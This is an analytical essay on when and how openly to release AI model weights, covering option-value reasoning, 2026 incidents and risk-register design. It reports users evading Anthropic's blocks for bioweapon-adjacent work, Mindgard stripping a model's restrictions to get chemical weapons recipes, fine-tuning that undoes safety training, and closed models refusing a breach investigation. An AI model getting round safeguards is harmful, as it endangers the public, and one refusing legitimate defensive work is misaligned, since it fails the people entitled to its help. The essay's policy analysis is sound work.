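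The 3.8 on the left side is the option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense. Holding the model back for six months would yield 16 if the developer learned nothing, and 19.8 with the review. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, describes the difference as a "shadow tax" on acting early, equal to the expected loss when the decision-maker would want to reverse the decision but couldn't. The OECD prefers to count only the improvement over the best choice without waiting, which here is 19.8 − 18 = 1.8. Both definitions lead to the same decision, but a developer that has already included the later choice in its calculation, as this example does, shouldn't add option value again as a benefit of caution.

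Some of the rule's assumptions also favour waiting. One is that the review never blocks a safe model. If it wrongly blocked one safe model in ten, waiting would be worth only 17.8, and immediate release would be the better choice even if the review caught every dangerous model.

Another assumption is that the developer publishes whenever the review finds nothing, which is reasonable when danger is rare. But suppose p is 10% and the review catches only half of dangerous models. After a clean review, the chance of danger is still about 5.3%, and the expected harm of 21 exceeds the benefit of 20, so the developer should keep the model closed.

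### What a developer can learn without releasing

Everything so far depends on s, the chance that the review finds the danger. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish two kinds of learning that affect it. In independent learning, the information comes from a source other than the irreversible act, such as biologists studying a forest's plants while the forest still stands. In dependent learning, only the act produces the information. For instance, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off a coast. If people can learn only by acting, the argument for waiting becomes an argument for at least some action.

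Fisher and Hanemann thought that what can be learned only by developing mostly concerns the benefits, while research can usually reveal the environmental costs in advance. Much the same seems true of open models. Before a release, nobody can say which hospitals, start-ups or security teams will adopt a model or what they will build with it, but the developer can test privately for known dangers, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

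Emergent risks fit this division badly because people may discover them only through wide use. For such risks, s may be close to zero however long the review lasts. But Fisher and Hanemann also ask how much development is needed to obtain the information, and a little may be enough. A developer can learn a good deal while keeping the weights private, by giving outside researchers controlled access to the model or by selling hosted access to the public and observing how people use it. It won't learn everything, because hosted users can't retrain the model as freely as people who hold the weights, and they behave differently when they know the company can see them.

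### Should open models stay behind the frontier?

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues make the best-known case for waiting in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accept that openness has been good for most software and for most AI so far. They worry about extreme harm from future models, meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. In the formula's terms, they think H could be very large. They also expect the balance between attack and defence to shift towards attackers, partly because fixing a flaw in a model is slow. They conclude that developers should not open some highly capable models, "at least not initially".

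Seger and colleagues expect that a model too risky to open today may become safe to open later, as society grows more resilient and safety techniques improve. The formula omits this change because it treats H as the same on both dates. They also propose measures, including structured access for researchers and auditors, that reduce b by providing some of the benefits of openness during the delay.

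*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an essay AI Frontiers published in 2025, weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, takes the opposing view. According to the essay, OpenAI approved that release partly because the model was weaker than its closed ones, including GPT-5, which followed two days later. Meta had delayed its largest open model and was citing "novel safety concerns" to justify withholding future ones. The essay describes this as an unspoken consensus among companies to release the weights of less capable models and keep the most capable ones closed.

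The AI Frontiers essay objects mainly that this caution gives up a lot, so b and B are larger than cautious people suppose. Companies that can't get the weights of a leading model can't inspect it for hidden faults, adapt it to their own field, or keep their data away from its developer. If everyone depends on such models, a few firms will control a basic technology. The essay also disputes p and H, pointing out that experts disagreed widely about the most serious dangers and that there are other ways to reduce harm, such as controlling the materials needed for weapons.

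The table shows how much these disagreements matter in the worked example. Each row changes only the assumptions named in it.

| Changed assumption | Release today | Wait for the review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 19.8 |
| Harm is 200, not 400 | 20 | 19.8 |
| Chance of danger is 0.3%, not 1% | 20.8 | 19.9 |
| Review catches only half of dangerous models | 18 | 17.9 |
| The same, but hosted access supplies half of b during the delay | 18 | 18.9 |
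| Review catches half, but defenders use the delay to cut the harm to 300 | 18 | 18.4 |

Small changes reverse the answer several times, so two careful people could agree on the method and most of the facts and still disagree about a release.

The essay argues that risk depends on how confident people are in an estimate as well as on probability and consequence, and that regulators should not restrict open models on low-confidence evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the theory of option value. If the true chance of danger is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%, the average is 1%, and the formula gives the same answer as it does for a well-established 1%. Waiting is valuable only when there is doubt that a review could resolve. The essay's argument is stronger if the doubt will not go away, because the delay then has a downside but no benefit.

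In August 2025, AI Frontiers wrote that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That no longer seems right for cybersecurity, because a year later Ament and colleagues got Firefox exploits from GLM-5.3, albeit in an experiment.

The strongest reason to keep open models somewhat behind the frontier is that the delay produces information. While a closed model of similar ability is in use, its developer can see what people try to do with it, and defenders can prepare. The essay concedes that the risks behind the frontier are increasingly well understood, while those at the frontier may be unfamiliar. But the loss b recurs with every generation of models, because people who need weights they can run privately would always be working with an older model.

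A long delay may also do irreversible damage. The OECD makes this point about climate policy, where a government that waits for better science avoids committing money but lets the planet warm in the meantime. If customers settle permanently on a few closed suppliers while open models lag, that loss belongs in b, and it could be much larger than six months of missed use.

The chance that a rival releases first, q, depends on how a developer's model compares with the best open ones. A company whose closed model is well ahead can hold it back for a few months with a fairly low q. For a company whose model is only about as good as the best open ones, q over six months may well be above one half, given that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 appeared within weeks of each other in the summer of 2026. On the assumed figures, waiting would then be worse than releasing immediately. By this formula, delay is therefore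 worthwhile mainly for models more capable than anything already open, which are the models that AI Frontiers most wants developers to publish.

### Two cases from 2026

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face made this dispute more concrete. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before the company knew who was responsible, the attackers got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. To reconstruct what they had done, the security team had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) reports that the team first tried closed models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part" of the work.

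The team switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left its systems. Forkast reports that Z.ai had released the model only in June. If Z.ai had held it back for a six-month review, Hugging Face could not have used it, so this is an example of the benefit b that a delay loses.

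It is harder to say how large the benefit was. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) calls effective defence impossible without the switch. Hugging Face's own account supports a more modest claim, since its staff could presumably have read the logs themselves, though more slowly, and an older open model might also have worked. Better access to closed models could have helped too. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders more use of its models, but that came after the emergency and wouldn't have kept the data in-house. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure, and adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

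A report that Anthropic (2026) published in September gives an example that supports keeping a model closed. It covers misuse of the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. McPhillips reports for CNN, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, that the users got round the company's regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their work, which in some cases may have included gain-of-function research (altering a pathogen in ways that could make it more dangerous). Anthropic banned the accounts, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate.

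Anthropic could do this only because the requests passed through its own servers. A developer of open weights would have had no accounts to ban. In a smaller case reported by CBS News, the security company Mindgard took a week to bypass the restrictions on the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, which then produced recipes for chemical weapons. Mindgard reported this to the model's developer, Moonshot AI, but someone who wanted to use the recipes would have had no reason to do so.

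Anthropic's evidence also deserves somewhat less weight because the company sells closed models and decided for itself which research looked dangerous. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes the users as researchers whose advanced work had potential dual uses, so some of them may have had legitimate aims. The report can't show how many people escaped detection. The bans also don't prove that Anthropic prevented any harm, since a banned user could turn to an open-weight model if a good enough one exists.

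On when to release, the Anthropic case is mainly about s. Months of monitored use can reveal attempts at misuse that no laboratory test would have anticipated, while the company can still respond to them. The Hugging Face case is about b. The two cases don't offset each other, because one concerns the analysis of computer attacks and the other concerns biology, and the right delay could depend on which of the two fields a model is mainly strong in.

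Dario Amodei took a similar position in his reply to the companies that defended open weights after the July attack. Help Net Security reports that he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but doubted that openness helps defenders more than attackers where attackers have a strong advantage. He wanted rigorous testing before release to determine whether a given model raises risk. Under the formula, such testing is worth waiting for only if the tests are good. With an s of 0.5, the review in the example isn't worth the wait.

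### When nobody can estimate p and H

The formula requires a probability and a size for the harm, and nobody knows either for the worst dangers. In the example, the decision changes at a p of about 0.53%, but no test available today could distinguish a 0.3% chance of catastrophe from a 1% chance. If a developer can only say that p is between 0.1% and 5%, the left side of the formula is between 0.38 and 19, so comparing it with 2 doesn't settle whether to wait.

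Even a correct average can leave out things that people care about. A 1% chance of losing 400 and a 0.01% chance of losing 40,000 have the same expected harm, and the formula treats them almost identically. Many people would not, particularly if the larger loss meant an epidemic. The formula also adds up everyone's gains and losses. A company bears the lost benefit b directly, through its customers and reputation, while most of H would fall on strangers, so a company that counts only its own gains and losses will tend to release too early.

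The OECD notes that waiting can still help when probabilities are unknown, if the delay reveals something about them. Otherwise, the decision-maker needs a rule that works without probabilities. Bouglet and Vergnaud's *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* studies irreversible choices under total uncertainty using the max-min rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

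Robust decision-making is a less extreme approach. The analyst lists many possible futures, works out how each option would perform in each, and looks for an option that does acceptably in most or all of them. If a promising option fails in some futures, the analyst tries to fix it and compares the options again. The table applies this method to the worked example. Its figures count everything that happens, including the effects of a rival's model.

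| Scenario | Release today | Wait for the review | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is safe, no rival | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Model is dangerous, review detects it, no rival | −378 | 0 | 0 |
| Model is dangerous, review misses it, no rival | −378 | −380 | 0 |
| Model is dangerous, rival publishes an equal one | −378 | −380 | −380 |

The max-min rule does poorly here because a single scenario can reverse its result, while the most likely outcome, a safe model, has no effect on it. With all four scenarios in the table, the rule selects releasing today, because −378 is slightly better than −380. If the analyst leaves out the rival, it selects never releasing.

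Waiting is a fairly robust option because it comes within 2 of the best result in three of the four scenarios. It does badly only when the review misses the danger. A better review would make that less likely. For example, outside specialists could test whether the model can be retrained to do harm, or the developer could offer hosted access for a period before releasing the weights. "Never release" falls at most 22 short of the best result for a single model, but a developer would lose that 22 on every safe model it withheld. After twenty safe models, the total loss of 440 would exceed the harm from one dangerous release.

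This way of deciding avoids false precision about p, but somebody still has to choose the scenarios and say what counts as acceptable. Anyone who considers a loss of 380 intolerable under any circumstances will reject waiting too, unless the review is nearly perfect. An emergent risk is by definition missing from the table, so an option can look robust just because nobody thought of the scenario in which it fails.

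## What should a risk register for an open release contain?

A developer that has thought through such scenarios should write them down, because whoever made the decision may have left the company by the time one of them happens. Many industries use a risk register for this, a maintained list of what a company knows about each risk and who must deal with it. The IADC Lexicon's *Risk Register*, an oil-drilling glossary entry, gives the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition, a "record of information about identified risks". Under a petroleum standard in the same entry, each risk typically gets a description, an action to take, a responsible person, a due date and the action's status.

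The register is the written part of a longer process. According to *Understanding ISO 31000*, by ProjectBalm, which sells register software, ISO's general risk management standard has an organisation establish the context, assess and treat its risks, and then monitor, review, record and report them. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides similar work into four functions. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) adapts these to foundation models. "Govern" covers assigning responsibilities, "Map" identifying risks in their context, "Measure" rating them, and "Manage" deciding whether to reduce, avoid or accept them.

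Parts of NIST's framework suit an open release well. It recommends that organisations track risks that nobody can measure yet and have a procedure ready for previously unknown ones. But it also recommends having ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that doesn't work as intended, which a developer can't do to downloaded copies.

### What changes when nobody can recall the product

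*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a register for AI developers in general. Each entry names an owner, gives the level of risk before and after safeguards, and lists measurable signs of the danger and of how well the safeguards work. It also states how good the safeguards must be at each level of danger and sets out a plan of action. Several of these items depend on the developer still controlling the model. For example, one suggested measure of a safeguard is how many times a month users get round it through the API, but nobody can count this for users who run downloaded weights.

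The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* identifies measures in an earlier framework for frontier models that depend on the developer's control, and proposes substitutes for them. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3, so a developer of open weights helped write guidance for its own kind of release. They don't propose a register, but much of what they recommend could go into one.

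Concordia AI and Z.ai judge a release by four things: the settings in which people will run the model, the people who might misuse it, what an expert could get out of the weights, and how much harm society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when the combined risk from the first three exceeds what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous this year and acceptable later, for instance after DNA suppliers start screening orders. The result places each model in a green, yellow or red zone. Developers can publish a green model in full, but should stage or restrict the release of a yellow one and suspend the release of a red one.

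The two organisations want the danger threshold set at a lower level of capability for open models than for closed ones, because an open release reaches every kind of attacker at once. They don't say how much lower. They call for a holistic judgment of the four factors, so two companies could in good faith put the same model in different zones.

Their evidence comes from published research, not their own tests, and is strongest on how easily safeguards can be removed. Researchers have undone safety training with a small number of harmful examples, and have broken leading "unlearning" methods, meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Models trained on data with hazardous material filtered out resist harmful fine-tuning far more strongly, with no loss on unrelated tasks, but a user can still supply the missing information through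 a search tool.

In a risk register for an open release, "risk after safeguards" has to mean the risk that remains after a capable person has tried to remove the safeguards. A developer can count filtered training data as lowering this risk somewhat, but refusals as hardly lowering it.

### The fields

A register for an open release could have eleven fields. The scenario field describes one harmful event in a sentence specific enough to test, such as "criminals attack browser users who haven't yet received a published fix". "Cyber misuse" is too broad to test.

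Describing the threat actor is difficult. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared the safety policies of twelve AI developers. Magic, a small American company, was unusually specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker at all. Zhang, in a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes rating every attacker on six attributes, each with four or five tiers.

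| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Main basis for the tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing services | Invents methods new to the field | A standard vocabulary for cyber threats |
| Prior domain knowledge | None | Intuitive mastery | Research on how people acquire skills, and on expertise in weapons programmes |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 people or more | A study of 254 cases from a terrorism database |
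| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, lasting facilities | A model of computer intrusions |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, plus single cases |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | 272 terrorism cases, plus data on computer intrusions |

Nearly all of the 40 plots cost less than $50,000, so the top financial tier depends on a few cases, such as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme, which cost about $69 million in today's money. The time tiers mix how long terrorists planned with how long intruders went unnoticed in a network (a median of 14 days in 2025). Zhang admits this and treats both as rough proxies for the planning of AI misuse, which neither dataset was built to capture.

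The tiers also leave room for error. In one worked example, Zhang describes a criminal group of five with "intermediate" AI skills and rented infrastructure, but codes its skill as "advanced" and places its infrastructure in the tier for equipment that attackers control themselves. If the taxonomy's inventor can make these mistakes, two companies might well code the same attacker differently. Even so, six filled-in boxes are definite enough for a critic to dispute, while a description like "moderately skilled" is not.

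Attackers can also divide the work. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it, and people with no technical skill can then download the result. The field should therefore name both who alters the model and who uses it.

The route to harm lists the steps between the download and the damage. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation trace accidents this way, and Campos and colleagues recommend it for AI because experts can then estimate how much a model changes the odds at each step. For open weights, the list also shows where somebody other than the developer could stop an attack.

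The baseline names what the same person could already use, and it needs a date because the best rival changes so fast.

A risk register should have separate fields for evidence and confidence, because a precise test score can still be weak evidence about the danger. Zhang cites Anthropic's admission that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A register should record such a result as low confidence rather than low risk.

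A warning sign is something to watch, and a review trigger is the point at which the company has to reopen its decision. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) has a risk register for an AI tool that helps analysts look for intruders. It pairs each failure, such as a reference to a database field that doesn't exist, with a control and a "management trigger". The re-test triggers that Concordia AI and Z.ai propose mostly concern a developer's own changes, for example to its training data or release method. After an open release, other people make most of the changes. Campos and colleagues help here by including outside indicators, such as more use of language models in cybercrime or better software for running them.

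The risk owner is one named person. Campos and colleagues want that person to be a senior manager other than the chief risk officer, who should challenge risk decisions rather than make them.

An ordinary register lacks the field "Action still possible after release." The developer should fill it in before publishing, because a weak answer is a reason to demand stronger evidence in the rest of the entry. The last field is the date of the next review, when the developer can catch slow changes that never set off a trigger.

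### A filled-in register

Suppose a company plans a 1 December 2026 release of a model that writes text and code, makes images, and runs on one data-centre GPU. The test results and triggers below are invented. The GLM-5.3 figure comes from the Firefox experiment by Ament and colleagues, and the first two attackers follow Zhang's worked examples. Each column is one entry, though a working register would normally use rows.

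| Field | Cyber misuse | Biological misuse | Sexual images made without consent | Risks not yet identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Criminals attack browser users before a published fix reaches them | A radicalised researcher gets help with work on a dangerous pathogen | Someone makes and shares sexual images of an acquaintance | Unknown |
| Threat actor | Five people, up to $1 million, one week | One graduate biologist, under $1,000, up to six months | A hobbyist alters the model; a person with no skills uses it | Anyone with a copy, including people who mean no harm |
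| Route to harm | Study the fix, write an exploit, lure victims to a web page | Remove refusals, plan the work, solve problems in a shared laboratory | Download an altered version, add photos from social media | Unknown |
| Baseline (October 2026) | GLM-5.3, about $1,000 per exploit | Best open rival, retrained in the same way | Photo editors and existing open image models | Incidents with earlier open models |
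| Evidence | Retrained copy needs $2,000 per exploit | Retrained copy leads by 3 points on laboratory troubleshooting | Recognisable faces in 90 of 100 harmless test images, against 70 for the best open rival | 200 hours of open-ended testing found nothing new |
| Confidence | Medium: no test on live targets | Low: the error margin is 4 points | High on ability, low on the number of victims | Very low |
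| Warning sign | Cheaper exploits with new agent software | Higher scores with new tools | Altered versions advertised for this purpose | Reports that fit no other entry |
| Review trigger | Under $500 per exploit | A lead of 5 points or more | Ten verified complaints in a month | One serious incident, or three similar minor ones |
| Owner | Head of security | Head of biosecurity | Head of user safety | Deputy chief executive |
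| Action still possible after release | Warn software makers; hold back the next version | Alert authorities and DNA suppliers; hold back the next version | Ask hosts to remove altered versions; help victims with complaints | Investigate from a reserved budget; stop further releases |
| Next review | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 | 1 February 2027 | 1 February 2027 |

The biological result in the register is too imprecise to support a decision, so the company should run more tests before December, while the weights are still private. Cyber misuse looks like the least of the three known problems, because attackers already have a cheaper tool.

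The image column is the most worrying because the model is clearly better at the harmful task than its open rivals, and the company can do little once the weights are out. A hidden label in each image wouldn't help much, since people who run the model themselves can switch labelling off or remove it by fine-tuning, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The company might sensibly release only the part that handles text and code, without image generation.

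### What can stand in the last column

The last column is for risks that nobody has identified yet, so most of it looks empty. It can still record arrangements for detecting new dangers and responding to them.

The developer can't see how people use downloaded copies of the model, but it can monitor use indirectly. Concordia AI and Z.ai suggest three methods: following patterns of abuse on comparable closed services, checking the altered versions that people post publicly, and sharing early warnings with other developers. They concede that these methods give less visibility than a closed provider has. Such monitoring will miss a careful attacker on private hardware, and will work better for harms that spread openly.

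Incident reports can reach the company from users, victims, researchers and its own staff. They all need to go to one address, and somebody has to compare them, because three complaints that look minor to three different teams may have the same cause. Campos and colleagues also recommend anonymous channels for employees, who may discover a new danger by chance and hesitate to tell their managers.

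Without a reserved budget, an investigation will compete with the next product for money and GPUs. There is no established figure, but a reasonable minimum seems to be enough to repeat the main pre-release tests once and pay two investigators for a few months. The company should set the money aside before the release, when it is still trying to justify publishing.

Finally, the column should name a person with authority to reopen the decision. In the example this is the deputy chief executive, because the heads of security and biosecurity may each think that an unfamiliar problem is the other's responsibility. Reopening the decision can still mean halting the next version, switching off the company's own hosted copy, paying for a fix or publishing a warning. Naming someone does little good if they need approval from the team that wants to ship the next version.

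### Why the register has no red, yellow and green scores

Many registers rate each risk by likelihood and severity and combine the two ratings in a coloured grid called a risk matrix. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such grids can rank risks wrongly. Suppose likelihood counts as low below 10% a year, and severity counts as low below a $100 million loss. A risk is low if both ratings are low, medium if one is high, and high if both are high.

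| Invented risk | Yearly chance | Loss if it happens | Matrix rating | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% (low) | $90 million (low) | Low | $8.1 million |
| B | 12% (high) | $10 million (low) | Medium | $1.2 million |
| C | 1% (low) | $10 billion (high) | Medium | $100 million |

The matrix ranks B above A, although A is nearly seven times as large. It also gives B and C the same rating, although C is more than 80 times as large. A manager who dealt with the risks in order of colour would spend money on B before A, and would have no reason to deal with C before B.

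Cox found that the errors are worst when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. A matrix can then do worse than ranking the risks at random. In his example, if frequency equals 0.75 minus severity and both scales split at 0.5, every risk rated low is larger than every risk rated medium. Open models probably come close to this case, since people often use them to make sexual images, which harm one victim at a time, while a biological attack would be very rare and could kill thousands.

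Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, checked how much this matters in practice by placing twelve infections that Canadian patients could catch from blood transfusions in a matrix. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires, but the risks rated medium were still larger than those rated low. The ranking went wrong only after they added four artificial cases from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated medium, with risk values of 0.21 and 0.50, while a real virus with an estimated value of 10 was rated low. The real data did confirm another of Cox's complaints, because the low band contained risks that differed by a factor of about 1,000.

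Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not let them determine the result. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, similarly defends matrices as effective for getting quick results in a workshop and for presenting data, but accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings with them.

This is a fair defence of a matrix as a meeting aid, but a weaker one for a permanent record on which a company bases an irreversible decision. A register doesn't need a matrix. The example above works without one by giving test results, error margins and reasons for doubt. For the worst events, a range such as 0.1% to 5% at least shows readers how little anyone knows, which a yellow square in a matrix would hide.

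### Risks that the authors did not imagine

A more serious worry is that a register contains only the risks its writers thought of, and may give managers false confidence about everything else. The usual advice to keep registers short can make this worse. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which offers a draft register for AI agents, suggests keeping only risks supported by academic research or industry cases. That avoids a list of hundreds of far-fetched risks, but it also excludes any danger that has no precedent.

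A risk register can omit even known risks. Concordia AI and Z.ai refer to red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, mass manipulation and loss of control over AI, but they mention deepfakes only when discussing labels on AI-made content. Zhang deliberately covers only cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. A company that took its list of risks from these two documents would leave out sexual images, although Kapoor and colleagues found considerable added risk in that area in 2024.

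Campos and colleagues would let a developer leave out a risk from the literature only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and would require the developer to record the reason in writing. Catalogues of AI risks are long (MIT's AI Risk Repository lists more than 1,700), so a workable compromise is a short register plus a longer list of rejected risks, with a sentence explaining each rejection. After an incident, investigators could see whether the developer had overlooked the risk or dismissed it.

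Campos and colleagues also recommend open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of harms. Their example is a model that can read very long texts. Its developer may have checked what the model learned about biology in training but missed that a user can now give it many papers to learn from in the prompt. Testers who find such a risk before the weights are released can turn part of the last column into a proper entry.

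None of this proves that a register is complete. The better reason to keep one is that a company with a named person, a budget and a record of its assumptions will react faster to a surprise than one that first has to work out who is responsible.

### Do developers publish their registers?

It is unclear whether any developer of open-weight models publishes a full register. Companies may keep them internally, and Campos and colleagues describe theirs as a tool for a company's own employees. The nearest evidence is Zhang's survey of safety policies published by April 2026, which includes at least three companies that have released open weights (Google, Meta and OpenAI). Their policies describe some of the attackers they worry about. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not disclosed such information. For gpt-oss, OpenAI also published the attacker it assumed,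 the rival models and the test scores, which would fill several fields of a register.

The release of GLM-5.3 shows why outsiders would want to see a risk register. Concordia AI and Z.ai present the release as a good example. Vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access through an API followed, and Z.ai published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. This account comes from Z.ai's own statement. Z.ai may have known that the model could build working Firefox exploits and judged the added risk acceptable, or its testers may have missed this capability. A published register entry with a baseline and a review trigger would have let outsiders tell which happened.

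Publishing a detailed route to harm could instruct an attacker. Barrett and colleagues would let developers leave security vulnerabilities out of public documents, especially if auditors can see them. Zhang proposes a public registry, with sensitive details removed, where developers would file their attacker profiles before they know the test results, much as economists register trials in advance. This would prevent developers from assuming a weaker attacker after seeing a worrying score.

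## Does stating the purpose of a release help to choose how open it should be?

One proposal is that a developer should write down the purpose of a release first and then choose the least open form that serves it. Publishing weights is worth the extra risk only if a less open form wouldn't serve the same purpose, and the developer can't judge that before deciding what the purpose is. A risk register doesn't settle this, because it covers only what could go wrong with the release.

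The AI Policy and Governance Working Group suggested a similar approach in its comment to NTIA, though it was advising a government. It asked officials to be clear about the national goals of broad access, and then to look for kinds of staged or structured access that support them. It discussed four goals: more innovation, less concentration of expertise and power, transparency, and safety and security. Structured access means giving chosen users controlled use of a model without handing over its weights. The group noted that a hosting platform can control who uses a model, for what purposes and under what conditions.

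NTIA's Question 8 was a natural place to propose a list of purposes for releases. Neither the working group nor Hugging Face's *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration Request for Comments* proposed one, though another comment may have. The closest thing to a list of purposes is by Basdevant and colleagues, who list 15 benefits that openness can bring, from reproducible research to cheaper public procurement. Their list covers openness in general, and they leave for later work which parts of a model matter for which use.

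The six purposes below come from documented releases. Solaiman and colleagues note that developers rarely if ever share how they reach release decisions, so readers partly have to infer the purposes from what each developer published and on what terms. A purpose here means the developer's reason for publishing, not the uses a licence permits.

### Six purposes, and models built to do harm

Scientific reproduction needs the most openness. In May 2023 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published Pythia, a suite of 16 language models. According to Basdevant and colleagues, it included 154 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) for each model and tools to rebuild the exact sequence of training data. If a developer says a release is for science but publishes only the weights, the release doesn't fit its purpose, because nobody else can repeat the training. But the models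 don't have to be powerful. When the Allen Institute for AI released OLMo in 2024 with its full data, code and training logs, the first models had only 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. A stated purpose can therefore limit how capable a model needs to be, as well as how open.

The access needed for safety research and audits depends on the question being studied. Hugging Face explains that measuring a model's energy use means running it on controlled hardware, and that tests for memorised training data need internal values that APIs don't consistently provide. Outsiders can study a model's answers through an API, but the company may change the model without telling them. Clear examples of releases for this purpose are hard to find, but one is Google DeepMind's Tracr (2023). The Institute for Security and Technology describes it as a tool that turns readable programs into transformer models,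 the type of network behind most language models. Tracr isn't a foundation model, but researchers know how the models built with it work, so they can check whether their methods of interpreting models find the right answer.

StarPII is a defensive tool that identifies personal data in text. BigCode, an open project that builds code-writing models, used it to remove such data from its training set.

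Meta's Llama 2 is a fairly clear case of a release meant to build a commercial ecosystem. Meta and Microsoft released it in July 2023, free for research and business use, with a guide to fine-tuning. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had said of the first LLaMA that "the platform that will win will be the open one". Llama 2's licence has special terms for companies with more than 700 million users and forbids using the model to train other models. These terms make sense if the aim is to attract small developers without helping large rivals.

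National strategy is harder to separate from commerce. In May 2023, Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council released Falcon 40B for research and commercial use. A month later, President Macron announced funding for an open "digital commons" of French-made generative AI. The United States and China now also have policies on open models.

Some releases are meant to reach the general public. Stability AI offered its image generator as a public demo, a test version of a software product and a full download. These forms served different people, since someone who only wants to make a picture doesn't need to download the weights.

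Hugging Face distinguishes models designed for harmful uses, such as harassment or making sexual images without consent, from dual-use models, which have both good and bad uses. It compares the models designed for harm to malware. Its example of a model whose use it has limited is GPT-4chan, whose training led it to produce a disproportionate amount of harassing text.

The table proposes a form and two checks for each purpose. These are starting points because no agreed standard exists for any of them.

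| Purpose and example | Least access that would serve it | Evidence owed before release | What would show failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific reproduction (Pythia) | Weights, data, code and checkpoints, for a model no stronger than the research needs | An outside team can repeat part of the training from the published material | After a year, no outsider has reproduced a result |
| Safety research and audit (Tracr) | Hosted access to study behaviour; weights for vetted teams that study the internals | A list of planned studies that hosted access can't support | Approved teams publish nothing, or the weights leave the group |
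| Defensive tools (StarPII) | Hosted access for vetted defenders; a gated download if their data must stay in-house | A test of how much the tool would help an attacker | Defenders ignore it, or attackers adopt it |
| Commercial ecosystem (Llama 2) | An API with fine-tuning, or a download if customers can't use an API | Tests of a retrained copy against rival models; customers who need the weights | Few outside products depend on having the weights |
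| National strategy (Falcon 40B) | Weights for domestic institutions; a public download if the aim is adoption abroad | A risk assessment by someone independent of the sponsoring government | Domestic users still depend on foreign models |
| Wider public access (Stability AI's image generator) | A free or cheap hosted service | Safeguard tests in the languages and age groups it will reach | Most users already had something as good |
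| Built for harm (GPT-4chan) | None for the public; vetted researchers at most | A research question that no existing model or dataset can answer | Anyone uses it outside the study |

Reproduction is the only purpose that always requires an ungated download. Whether a commercial release needs one depends on the customers, and whether a national release does depends on the country's aims. More restricted access is often enough for the other purposes.

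### From a purpose to a form of access

The right level of openness doesn't guarantee that the intended users can use the model. Solaiman and colleagues divide access into three parts. Resourcing is the hardware and money people need to run the model. Technical usability is whether they have the skills, interface, documentation and licence to use it. Utility is whether the model does what they need, for example whether it works in their language or accepts inputs as long as theirs.

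Suppose the company from the risk register example says its purpose is to help small software firms whose contracts forbid sending code to outside servers. Resourcing looks fine, since the model runs on one data-centre GPU. For usability, the firms need clear instructions and a licence they can understand without a lawyer. For utility, they need a model that writes good code and can handle long files, but they don't need it to generate images. The purpose therefore gives the company a second reason, besides the risk, to leave out image generation.

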